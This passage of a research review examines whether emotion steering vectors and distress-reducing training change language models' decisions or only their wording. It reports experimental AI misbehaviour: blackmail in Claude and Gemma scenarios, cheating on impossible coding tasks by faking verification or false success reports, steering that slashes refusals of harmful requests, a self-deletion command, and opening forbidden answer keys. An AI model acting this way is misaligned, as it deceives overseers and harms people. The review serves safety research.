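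This helps explain why Zhu and Zhu could steer a model for only a few tokens and keep much of the effect. A few words can establish who is speaking, and after that the text keeps the character in place without the vector. "Character" therefore has a weaker sense here than in ethics. *Functional Emotion Without Character* follows Aristotle in treating character as a stable organisation of dispositions, and argues that this requires a history built up from emotional episodes and a self-model that ties that history to lasting values. A part that a model plays for one conversation falls well short of this, but it can still have dispositions while it lasts, as Lewis's annoyed man really is irascible until he calms down.

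### Steering as a change in the odds

The belief-updating model of Bigelow and colleagues turns the idea of choosing among characters into a formula. The user gives the model N example answers in the style of a persona, and the researcher adds a steering vector with strength m. Then

log odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, which measure how likely the model was to adopt the persona before it saw any examples. The constant a measures how strongly the steering vector works, and γ measures how much the examples count. The exponent makes each example add less than the one before.

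To see how it behaves, take a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the examples contribute √N. The formula gives these probabilities of an answer that fits the persona:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% |

Steering adds 2 to the log odds in every row, which changes the probability most when the odds are near even. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to reach even odds. Here it takes 16 without steering and 4 with it. In the real data, which covered personas such as a psychopath and a narcissist, the predicted and observed numbers of examples needed correlated at 0.97.

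In each question, the model was asked whether it would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the result rules out the simplest version of the output-bias view, in which the vector merely favours "yes".

Bigelow and colleagues assume in their formula that the probability of a persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona, and they never measure that belief separately. Any mechanism that adds a constant to the log odds of the matching answers would fit the formula just as well, whether or not the model represents a persona. The formula also fails when steering becomes too strong, and it treats each persona as either present or absent. In phi-4-mini, a small model, steering had no clear effect.

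### Predictions that separate the three views

On the third view, steering with the same emotion should have different effects on characters who respond to that emotion differently. Suppose a prompt describes the assistant as someone who asks for help when desperate, and a researcher then adds the "desperate" vector during an impossible coding task. The model should ask for help more often if steering works through the character, but cheating should still rise despite the prompt if the vector promotes it directly, either as a general disposition or as a bias towards shortcuts.

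Another test would be to have a model write a negotiation between a buyer and a seller, with the vector active only during the buyer's lines. If steering changes the character, the buyer should accept worse terms while the seller holds firm or takes advantage. If both sides gave way, the vector would have changed something broader than one character. If only the buyer's wording changed, that would support the output-bias view.

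Repeated sampling at a moderate steering strength could show whether steering alters one character or selects among several. If it selects, some replies should be very desperate and others ordinary. If it alters a single character, most replies should be a little more desperate than usual. The test needs a graded measure, such as how bad a deal the character will accept, because classifying each run only as blackmail or not can't distinguish these possibilities.

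### Whether the question moves to the character

Even if a model has no feelings of its own, we can ask whether steering changes what its character feels or only what the character shows. A novelist can write a calm woman or a frightened one who is determined to hide her fear. The two may talk in exactly the same way for several pages, but they will act differently once nobody is watching. A vector that produces calm sentences might select either character.

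Training could select the wrong character by accident. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the model may infer that the assistant believes otherwise and is lying. They expect a similar problem if developers train an assistant to be emotionless. The character would then be surface acting, even if the model had nothing to hide.

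Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the character accounts for everything, and they describe two extremes. At one, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, with no aims beyond portraying the Assistant plausibly. Changing the character's dispositions would then change all the dispositions that matter in that conversation. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. Steering could then make the character genuinely calm, but the model might still stop playing that character when it had something to gain.

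## Whether steered emotion changes decisions in other models

The evidence that steering emotion changes a model's choices comes mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which only Anthropic can steer internally. If the effect is general, it should also appear in open models, whose weights anyone can download. The emotion representations themselves do appear in open models. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant. Its 171 emotion vectors differed mainly along an axis that correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar axis in two smaller models, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83.

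A model can represent an emotion in a way that is not useful for steering. In GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights, a direction built from pairs of frightening and peaceful scenes separated ten new pairs perfectly at every layer. But adding the direction while the model answered a question about a roommate's private messages produced only one readable reply. That reply, at low strength, stayed on topic but invented a romantic betrayal. At higher strengths, the model kept repeating that it was confused or angry. Subtracting the direction made the text incoherent.

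*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine of its models, including GPT-2, responded to emotion steering. But the response it measured was a rise in the activation of the added emotion, which is close to circular. Only a change in the models' choices could show that steering affects their dispositions.

### Blackmail in Gemma

*Gemotions*, an open replication project, repeated Anthropic's blackmail scenario on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 runs per condition. The unsteered model blackmailed the executive 86% of the time. The rate was 82% with "calm" added, 89% with "desperate" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted.

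All three changes are in the same direction as in Claude. But with 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on each difference from the unsteered rate is about 10 percentage points, and even the widest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of the usual standard for significance. The project notes that the high starting rate left little room for an increase. That doesn't explain why "calm", which had plenty of room to lower the rate, lowered it by only 4 points. The project steered only one layer at one strength, so stronger steering or steering more layers might have had a larger effect. The test is too weak to confirm or refute Anthropic's finding.

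### Small models in strategic games

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, ran the broadest test. They steered 23 small models, most with between 0.5 and 4 billion weights, in seven games from economics. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The researchers set the games in stories based on the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and ordinary jobs. They also removed emotional words from the options so that a model could not pick one just because its wording matched the steering vector.

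They built vectors for six emotions from people's descriptions of events in their lives, then added them at every token in the middle third of the layers. Their first measure was how far steering moved the choice in either direction:

drift = average of |steered choice − neutral choice| / (range of possible choices)

The second, aligned drift, is positive when the choice moves the way human studies predict for that emotion and negative when it moves the other way. Suppose a model can return between 0 and 10 coins to a partner and normally returns 4. If an anger vector lowers this to 2, the drift is 0.2. If people also return less when angry, the aligned drift is 0.2 as well. If the vector instead raised the return to 6, the drift would still be 0.2 but the aligned drift would be −0.2.

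Here are the averages for six of the models when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing:

| Model | Drift, emotion vectors | Drift, random vectors | Aligned drift, emotion vectors | Aligned drift, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3 1B | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
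| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Random vectors moved the choices slightly more than emotion vectors did in all 23 models. Most of the drift therefore can't be attributed to emotion, since any push of this kind changes a small model's decisions. The gap between the two columns is suspiciously regular, staying between 0.005 and 0.008 in every model although the drift itself varies threefold, so someone should repeat the control. When Lin and colleagues let three Qwen2.5 models answer with some randomness, the choices differed significantly from the unsteered ones in 256 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength, but that comparison can't show that the emotion was responsible either.

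The remaining effect is the aligned drift, which random vectors don't reproduce. It is about 6% or 7% of the possible range in the most responsive models and practically zero in the Gemma models. It also varies by game. Several models followed the human pattern quite closely when they had to accept or reject an offer, with aligned drifts above 0.3. In a bidding game where players are tempted to keep raising their bids to avoid a loss, some models moved slightly in the wrong direction.

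The steering may also have failed to produce some of the intended emotions. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 models to name their current emotion while steering one layer at a time. "Anger" became the preferred answer in up to 29 of 88 layers, but "fear" did in at most 7. The options contained no emotional words, but the models' reasoning did. In Qwen3, longer reasoning came with more emotional words and more drift, so steering may have affected choices partly through the reasoning text.

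### Refusal and agreement

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the vectors for 27 emotions to two axes, valence and arousal, and steered Llama-3.1-8B along each. Raising arousal to the strongest setting cut refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Lowering arousal raised refusals on two other sets from 20% and 8% to 86%. Steering along nine random directions left the refusal rate within two or three percentage points of its usual level.

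Arousal also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. On political questions, the sycophancy rate was normally 78%, but it fell to 61% with lower arousal and rose to 84% with higher arousal. Valence had less regular effects, since both more pleasant and less pleasant states reduced sycophancy. The effect of arousal on refusal also appeared in two Qwen3 models.

These are large changes in what a model will do, but Sun and colleagues offer an explanation, lexical mediation, that fits the output-bias view. Refusals tend to start with the same few words. "I can't" appeared in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its other answers. If steering makes such words less likely, the model may comply because it never began to refuse.

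The paper's most direct test held the scores of 21 refusal and compliance words at their unsteered values while the model wrote. Under mild low-arousal steering, this cut refusals from 90% to 44%. But it also cut refusals from 86.5% to 26% without steering, when holding the scores at their unsteered values should have changed nothing, so the procedure evidently disrupts refusal by itself. With the scores held, steering still raised refusals from 26% to 44%, which suggests that the vector can act through something other than these 21 words.

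The explanation also doesn't fit very well with the geometry of the model's output step. Refusal words and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal there, yet steering arousal controlled refusal better. Sun and colleagues accept that steering may also work through other mechanisms, such as planning or attention. Word probabilities probably explain part of the effect on refusal, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

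The same study also put 15 negative emotional phrases in front of 750 requests. All 15 moved the activations towards unpleasant, low-arousal states and increased refusals, by 30 points in the strongest case. So ordinary text can shift the activations and the behaviour together, as the added vector does. This is some evidence that the vector imitates a natural influence on refusal, although the phrases could have increased refusals for other reasons.

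### Raising a behaviour and suppressing it

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a forum post by an independent researcher, describes a case where adding a direction made a behaviour more common, but removing it did not seem to make the behaviour rarer. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, so its figures need particular caution.

The researcher gave Gemma 2 2B a coding task that it had already failed seven times, with a threat of shutdown if it failed again. Nobody had trained the model to cheat, but each scenario offered it a way to do so. The researcher then steered it with a combined "calm" and "confident" vector, in 50 runs per condition:

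| Way of cheating | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Report a false success to a web service | Not tested | 56% | 43% |

The same vector increased one kind of cheating and reduced the others. Someone who had tried only the first scenario would conclude that calm confidence makes the model dishonest. Steering in either direction reduced the copying of stored answers, which could easily result from a general disturbance to the model.

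The researcher also trained probes to predict cheating from activations during the reply, then subtracted the probes' directions from the activations at every token. Cheating did not fall consistently. For one direction, average cheating across three conditions did not change according to one judge model and fell by 9 points according to another, mostly because of a single condition. Even with no intervention, one judge labelled 80% of replies in the first scenario as cheating and the other labelled 33%. These measurements can rule out a large and consistent reduction, but not a moderate one.

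Suppression might fail where induction works if a model can reach the same shortcut by several routes. Strengthening one route would then be enough to increase cheating, but blocking it would leave the others open. Joshi and colleagues raise this distinction between a sufficient cause and a necessary one.

The post attributes the failure to the type of intervention, because adding directions worked and suppressing them didn't, but the source of the directions could equally explain the difference. The researcher added only vectors built from contrasting stories and suppressed only directions taken from probes. Subtracting a story vector did lower cheating. For example, subtracting a vector built from stories about authorised and unauthorised agents cut one kind of cheating from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 72%. That vector represents a situation rather than an emotion, which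 fits Peiris's idea that emotion vectors may stand in for situations.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) is a better test of whether a direction's source matters, because it compares directions added in the same way in two open models. Steering along the direction that best indicated risk did not change the size of the bet, but steering along the difference between the model's own bold and cautious bets did. So a direction can predict a decision accurately even if steering either way along it doesn't change the decision. A failed attempt to suppress cheating with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour resists suppression.

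### Steering towards generosity and towards harm

Two studies of vectors unrelated to emotion show how hard it can be to interpret an effect on decisions. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another. The prompt gave the model a gender and an age, said whether it would meet the recipient, and described the choice either as giving or as possibly taking. Of 1,000 unsteered trials, 571 passed an arithmetic check, and the model gave half in about 65% of those.

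Ma took the difference between activations for female and male characters, removed what it shared with the other variables, and kept only the part along the direction separating trials where the model gave $10 from trials where it gave nothing. Ma then added this vector at 31 layers and 61 strengths, running 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 settings. Female and male characters differed significantly in how often they gave anything in 320 settings, compared with about 95 expected by chance. But female characters gave more often in 315 of those 320, even where Ma had steered away from "female", and the strength of the steering barely correlated with the size of the difference (below 0.05).

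The design makes it hard to tell whether this is a failure of control, though it looks like one. Ma added a scaled copy of the direction for giving whether the model's character was male or female. This could make both characters more generous without changing the difference between them, which is what Ma analysed.

Steering can have much broader effects when the vector comes from harmful training. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and recorded how this changed their activations on the same prompts. They multiplied the average change by three and added it to the original models' activations while the models read a request and wrote the first three tokens of the reply. In Qwen3.5-27B, coherent harmful answers rose from 0% to 23% on one set of harmful requests and to 35% on another. The other five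 models tested also gave more harmful answers. A vector made the same way from training on secure code produced no harmful answers, and nearly every reply stayed coherent.

The secure-code control suggests that the vector's content matters. It isn't conclusive, because Cao and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to the same length, and they cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal. But the harmful answers had little to do with code, so the vector can't have worked simply by making the model repeat text from the training examples.

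In a separate test at the first 16 layers, Cao and colleagues varied the vector's strength. At its natural size, which is the size of the change that fine-tuning made there, the vector produced one harmful answer to 313 requests. At 2.5 times that size, it produced 117, and at five times, the replies were nearly all nonsense. The fine-tuned model had given harmful answers to about 20% of the same requests. This resembles the problem that Shih and colleagues found with tense and translation. However, fine-tuning acts at every layer and token, while the vector acted at only some of them, so the vector might need extra strength to compensate.

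### Traits, identities and self-reports

Researchers also call an effect dispositional when they have measured only how the model talks. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, ranging from personality traits to public figures, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for how well they expressed each target:

| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
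|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot give it knowledge. A model can sound anxious through a change that applies to almost any sentence, but it needs facts about Marie Curie's life to answer as her. Their conclusion is plausible, and it counts against the idea that a steering vector can call up a complete character.

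But they describe these dispositions as modifying how the model speaks, and the judge scored text, not decisions. An answer can express neuroticism very well without addressing the question well. Under steering, average relevance fell to 44 out of 100 and coherence to 49, while prompted answers scored about 80 or more on both. The high score for personality traits is therefore good evidence about the personality the model displays, but little evidence about what it would choose.

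Persona prompts show the gap between self-description and behaviour more clearly, because researchers have measured both in the same models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again along with a user's contrary opinion. Telling the models to be agreeable made them report much more agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but it didn't make them significantly more likely to give in to the user (0.03, p = 0.67). Without persona prompts, only about 24% of the links between reported traits and behaviour were significant, and about half of those matched the direction found in people, as expected by chance.

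This looks like surface acting, because the self-description changes while the behaviour stays the same. But personality questionnaires don't predict specific actions very well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. So in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in the specific task they were about to perform. Broad personality scores still predicted almost nothing, but when the models answered and acted in the same conversation, their stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 across three tasks, about as strongly as intentions do in people.

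When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the model's self-reports were no longer linked to its sycophancy. Apparently, it had been acting consistently with an answer it could still read. Self-reports were still linked to some behaviour that depended less on the immediate prompt, such as implicit bias. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent across conversations but had no matching effect on behaviour.

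Personas sometimes change behaviour. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) found meaningful changes in how models played, and *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the effects that carried over between stories came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. Unlike "agreeable", for example, "gives way when challenged" specifies what to do in a disagreement. An emotion vector, like "agreeable", may not specify an action, which would help explain why its effects vary so much from task to task.

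### Choices without emotional words

Choices like a bet or a single digit give the clearest test, because the answer itself has no tone. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) steers a model towards risk aversion and asks it to choose between shares and government bonds by answering only "1" or "2". The steering gradually shifts the choice towards bonds. Risk aversion isn't an emotion, but the result shows that a vector can affect a decision even when the model gives no explanation.

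*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares prompts and activation steering as ways to induce emotion in models choosing between gambles. A frightened person usually wants better odds before betting but still prefers a good bet to a bad one. In models that answered without reasoning first, choices often hardly depended on how good the bet was, even when the emotion had shifted them in the expected direction. A model that declines good and bad bets alike has acquired a general tendency to say "no" more than a fearful attitude to risk. Prompts could be just as indiscriminate in their effect, and with fear in the prompt, Qwen3-8B almost never gambled. Steered fear had more graded effects in models that reasoned first.

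*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes a larger effect in a model with one billion parameters. The model had to choose between a path where earlier travellers had been injured and one where they had arrived safely. Re-injecting an emotion vector raised the share of good choices from 15% to 67%, but only once the strength reached 0.20. Below 0.15 it had no effect, because the model's bias toward a particular colour or position determined its choice. Since the injuries did not affect the model's choices without strong steering, this result is a poor guide to how emotion works in more capable models.

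Emotion steering can therefore change choices in open models even when the options contain no emotional words. The evidence that the particular emotion matters is much weaker. In the strategic games, its effect was small, and absent in some models. Steering arousal had far larger effects on refusal, and random directions did not reproduce them, but the vector may directly promote or suppress the words the model uses to refuse. The Gemma blackmail test used a larger model and a more serious decision, but it had too few runs to detect a small or moderate effect.

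## What remains inside when displayed emotion is trained away

A steering vector stops acting once the researcher removes it, so a developer who wants a permanently calmer model has to train one. Training against distress is usually based only on the model's text. It makes calm replies more likely and distressed replies less likely, without specifying what should change inside the model. The training might remove the internal state behind the distress, or it might leave that state in place and teach the model not to write about it, which would be masking, and the model could sound equally calm either way.

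Most of the evidence comes from Google's Gemma models, which become distressed more easily than most. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured how nine models reacted when a user kept rejecting their answers, then trained the distress out of Gemma 3 27B and looked for what was left.

### Distress under repeated rejection

In a typical conversation, the model had to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, a puzzle with no solution. Whatever it answered, the user said it was wrong and told it to try again. Other conversations used factual questions or ordinary requests from real users. Some of the rejections were insulting or sarcastic. The conversations lasted three to eight turns.

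Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 replies per model, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each one from 0 to 10 by the most negative emotion it expressed. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, and a breakdown, such as a hundred sad faces in a row, scored 9 or 10. Only explicitly emotional language could raise the score, not long or repeated attempts at the puzzle. Replies scoring 5 or more counted as highly frustrated.

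Averaged over the test conditions, 35% of Gemma's replies were highly frustrated. In the eight-turn puzzles, its mean frustration score rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the last. By then, over 70% of its replies were highly frustrated. The rate was below 1% in every model outside the Gemma family and Google's related Gemini family.

Failure alone did not cause this, because the scores stayed flat at about 1.7 when the user answered "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting the solution, even though the puzzles were just as impossible. Gemma's replies also became more frustrated when it could read its earlier ones. When the researchers hid those earlier replies but kept the rejections, about 14% of its replies were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when it could read them. Removing distressed language therefore removes one cause of later distress, whatever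 else it does.

Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement to each rejection cut its mean frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration.

### Why imitation failed and preference training worked

The researchers kept the calmest of these reassured replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and used the results as training data. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Training on 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary ones, did not reduce frustration. A version based on replies from an enthusiastic puzzle teacher slightly increased it. Both versions also lengthened Gemma's average reply on puzzles with emotional rejections, from 447 words to 836 and 1,074 respectively. Soligo and colleagues suspect that the extra prose gave Gemma more room to express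 emotion.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Here each of 280 pairs contained a calm reply and a frustrated reply to the same kind of puzzle at the same turn. The standard DPO loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β[(log p(calm) − log p₀(calm)) − (log p(frustrated) − log p₀(frustrated))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, p₀ is the original model's probability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The researchers set β to 0.1. Before training, the square bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the calm reply's log probability then rises by 3 and the frustrated one's falls by 7, the bracket is 10 and the loss drops to 0.31. Imitation only raises the probability of calm replies, while DPO also pushes directly against the frustrated ones, which may be why it worked. Nothing in the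 formula refers to the model's internal state.

Training Gemma for one pass through the 280 pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs came only from number puzzles of up to three turns, but frustration also fell in factual questions, ordinary requests and eight-turn conversations. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

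The pairs were also mild. About 88% of the frustrated replies scored only 3 or 4, and one "calm" reply with a score of 0 included "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". If the model had only learned to avoid particular phrases, the effect would probably not have spread from these examples to full breakdowns. Training changed something more general, but the results would also fit a general habit of sounding composed.

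### Two checks on depth

Soligo and colleagues then tested whether DPO had changed only the emotion Gemma expressed. They had trained Gemma using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model's layers while its original weights stay fixed. To run the test, they repeated the training with adapters on only some of Gemma's 62 layers.

Adapters on the last 30 layers worked nearly as well as adapters on all layers. So did adapters on layers 25–30 or 30–35 alone, which brought the mean frustration score below 1.1 in every test. Adapters from layer 40 onwards had little effect, as did small sets between layers 40 and 50, so the location of the adapters mattered more than the number of weights trained.

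The researchers take this as some evidence that DPO changed internal emotional states, because a change in wording alone might have needed only the final layers. But the middle layers could also set a model's tone. The layer test shows that Gemma's displayed distress depends on computation before layer 40, but not whether the same computation affects Gemma's choices.

The other check read emotions from the activations. Soligo and colleagues sorted about 1,200 words in Gemma's vocabulary into anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness. They applied the model's output step directly to the residual stream at each layer, which gives every word a score s. The reading for an emotion is then

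E = average over the emotion's words of (s − m) / d

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that word's score in ordinary conversations. If anger had only two words, with standardised scores of 0.8 and 0.4, its reading would be 0.6. For readings over whole conversations, the researchers also removed the part that random words shared, because all the scores tended to rise and fall together.

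The original and trained models both processed the same frustrated replies. In one long conversation, the original model's anger reading averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn, while the trained model's sadness and anger readings never went above 0.2. Across twelve conversations, the highest negative readings were about 1.5 in the original model and about 0.5 in the trained model. The original model's readings were already raised 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words.

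Both models processed the same text, so calmer writing can't explain the difference. But the readout measures which words the activations favour, and DPO had trained the model to favour different words. This is nearly as circular as measuring a steering vector with a probe along the same direction. Rejection might also make Gemma more likely to cheat, but the readout would miss this if the activations responsible didn't favour words like "furious". Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when a measurement can be checked only against the emotion in the text.

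DPO made Gemma much less likely to start a spiral, but did not reliably get it out of one. The researchers took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, reworded them and had each model continue. The trained model's continuations were highly frustrated 38% of the time, less often than the original Gemma's but about as often as the base model's. Gemma could therefore still produce the distress it had been trained to avoid. This doesn't prove a hidden state, because language models tend to continue the text they are given, and no model in the comparison recovered consistently.

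### Calmer words with the same loss of confidence

In *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, ebt005 describes a small experiment called the Digital Grimace Scale, which looked for signs of distress outside the model's wording. It had a preregistered method and standard for success. Gemma 2 9B answered multiple-choice science questions, and after each correct answer it received a hostile message with the false claim that it was wrong.

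DPO trained one copy of the model to prefer less distressed replies and a placebo copy to prefer shorter ones, with the same settings and largely the same questions. On new questions, distress language fell by 65.8% in the first copy and by 34.2% in the placebo copy. But hostile feedback reduced the first copy's answer margin, a measure of how clearly a model favours its answer, as much as it had before training. Distress language was the only one of six outcomes that changed more in the first copy than in the placebo copy.

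Masking would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive. The experiment failed its own check that the training had worked, because distress language did not fall by the required 80% or more. There was also little distress to remove, since the replies used to build the pairs averaged 1.4 out of 10 for distress and none scored above 4. In 28% of the pairs, the preferred reply committed to an answer and the other did not, so the training may have taught firmness along with calm. A loss of confidence also need not be emotional, since even a calm model should become less sure of an answer when someone says it is wrong.

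The placebo is still a useful addition, because training that rewarded only brevity produced about half of the fall in distress language. Soligo and colleagues had no such control, but shorter replies can't explain their result, because their trained model's replies were nearly as long as the original's (433 words against 447 on the same puzzles).

### Self-deletion after twenty rejections

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Neil Shah extended the rejections to twenty turns and added a system prompt telling Gemma 3 27B that it could delete itself by writing a particular command. By the twentieth turn, the model had written the command in 49% of conversations about mathematics puzzles and 36% of those about ordinary requests. It almost never wrote the command when the user accepted its answers.

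Shah also tried to calm the model without training it. Once Gemma's replies had become frustrated, he rewrote all its earlier replies in a neutral tone and resumed the rejections. High frustration returned within five to seven turns. Soligo and colleagues had found that hiding Gemma's replies at every turn kept frustration low, so its own words amplify the distress. But Shah's result shows that continued rejection can bring the distress back after those replies are made neutral.

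Encouraging rejections, such as telling the model it was getting closer, cut self-deletion on the puzzles to about a quarter. But the conversations that lasted all twenty turns ended with more frustration than under neutral rejection. Shah compares this to a pressure cooker, in which encouragement holds the distress down until it breaks out more violently. Selection could also explain the pattern. Under neutral rejection, many of the most frustrated conversations had already ended in self-deletion and so dropped out of the average, while encouragement may have kept similar conversations going.

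*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training away Gemma's distress. Output consistency training taught Gemma to respond after many rejections much as it would to the original question alone. Activation consistency training tried to make its internal activations match those from the original question. The control was ordinary instruction training.

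| After 20 turns | Original | Instruction training | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly frustrated, ordinary requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Highly frustrated, puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Self-deletion, ordinary requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 45% |
| Self-deletion, puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% | 39% |

Training on activations did worse here than training on words, although it might be expected to reach deeper. Gautam and colleagues think the method had no clear target. The original question contains nothing that corresponds to the later rejections and failed attempts, so the activations for those have little to match. The method also acted on all parts of the activations equally, when only a small part may carry the frustration. Output consistency training avoids both problems because it specifies only the reply and lets the model produce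 it through any internal process. We can therefore infer little from its success about what happened inside the model.

This training changed the model's dispositions as well as the emotion it displayed. The model almost stopped deleting itself, and it refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, up from 49% (instruction training alone raised this to 65%). But when a prompt followed a question with biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler or Genghis Khan, the average score for how well the model's replies aligned with human values fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues suggest that learning to stay calm under rejection had generalised into cooperating with requests to play a role. The training may have worked by making the model more accommodating rather than by removing distress.

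On ordinary requests, the instruction-trained control showed more frustration than the original model but deleted itself less than half as often, so tone and action can change in different directions. Selection may again explain part of this result, if more of the control's frustrated conversations reached the last turn.

### What rejection still does to a calmer model

Self-deletion is dramatic, and a model may write the command because it suits a despairing speech. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested more practical kinds of misbehaviour. After up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, Gemma 3 27B had a chance to claim success on an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false claim or quit.

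Seven rejections raised the original Gemma model's rate of misbehaviour from 49% to 65%, mostly because it opened the answer key more often. Probes for frustration and desperation helped to predict this misbehaviour. A rise of one standard deviation on either probe multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. But even before any training against distress, a judge model's ratings of the frustration in Gemma's replies did not predict misbehaviour.

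The probes may track the cause of misbehaviour without being part of it. Adding a small "desperation" vector lowered the rate of misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, about as much as a random vector did.

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained five versions of the model. They trained three on the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone, and also trained two of these to find and fix errors. They trained the fourth to play a joyful character, and the fifth on invented documents that present failure as a normal part of long efforts. All five then continued the same conversations, in which the original model had written replies through seven rejections. The table shows how each version's next reply differed from the original's.

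| Training | Frustration probe (standard deviations) | Judged frustration (0–10) | Misbehaviour (points) | Extra misbehaviour due to rejection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration, with error-fixing | −0.42 | −1.47 | −18.5 | −3.8 |
| Neutral narration, with error-fixing | −0.31 | −0.68 | −16.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm narration only | −0.32 | −0.77 | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| Joyful character | −0.66 | −2.02 | −29.2 | −12.5 |
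| Documents about failure | −1.07 | −1.19 | −39.1 | −18.7 |

Every version sounded calmer, had lower probe readings and misbehaved less. All of them continued the same history, so these results didn't come just from calmer earlier replies of their own. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the training changed more than the model's writing, and the fall in misbehaviour supports that conclusion.

The last column, however, shows how training changed the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes compared with neutral conversation. The three models trained on narrated solutions showed no clear change. They behaved better in general, including after neutral conversations, but rejection still seemed to increase their misbehaviour by about as much as it had before training. In separate tests, the same kinds of training had clearly reduced the rise in frustration that rejection caused. This pattern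 would be expected if training weakened rejection's effect on displayed emotion more than its effect on action. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction in rejection's effect on misbehaviour.

The two versions that did become less sensitive to rejection were worse at detecting mistakes, so training a model to react less to failure may also make it less able to detect failure. The joyful character caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original model, and the model trained on documents about failure repaired far fewer faulty solutions.

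In the original model, self-reported negative emotion also outlasted displayed frustration. After the rejections, the researchers asked the model an unrelated question about a refrigerator, and the frustration judged in its replies fell almost to zero. When they then gave it a questionnaire about its feelings, it still reported more negative emotion than after a neutral conversation. This could reflect a state that persists even when the model replies calmly. But the model could read the whole conversation, so it may have inferred from its earlier replies how it ought to feel.

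### A newer model with calm reasoning and frustrated replies
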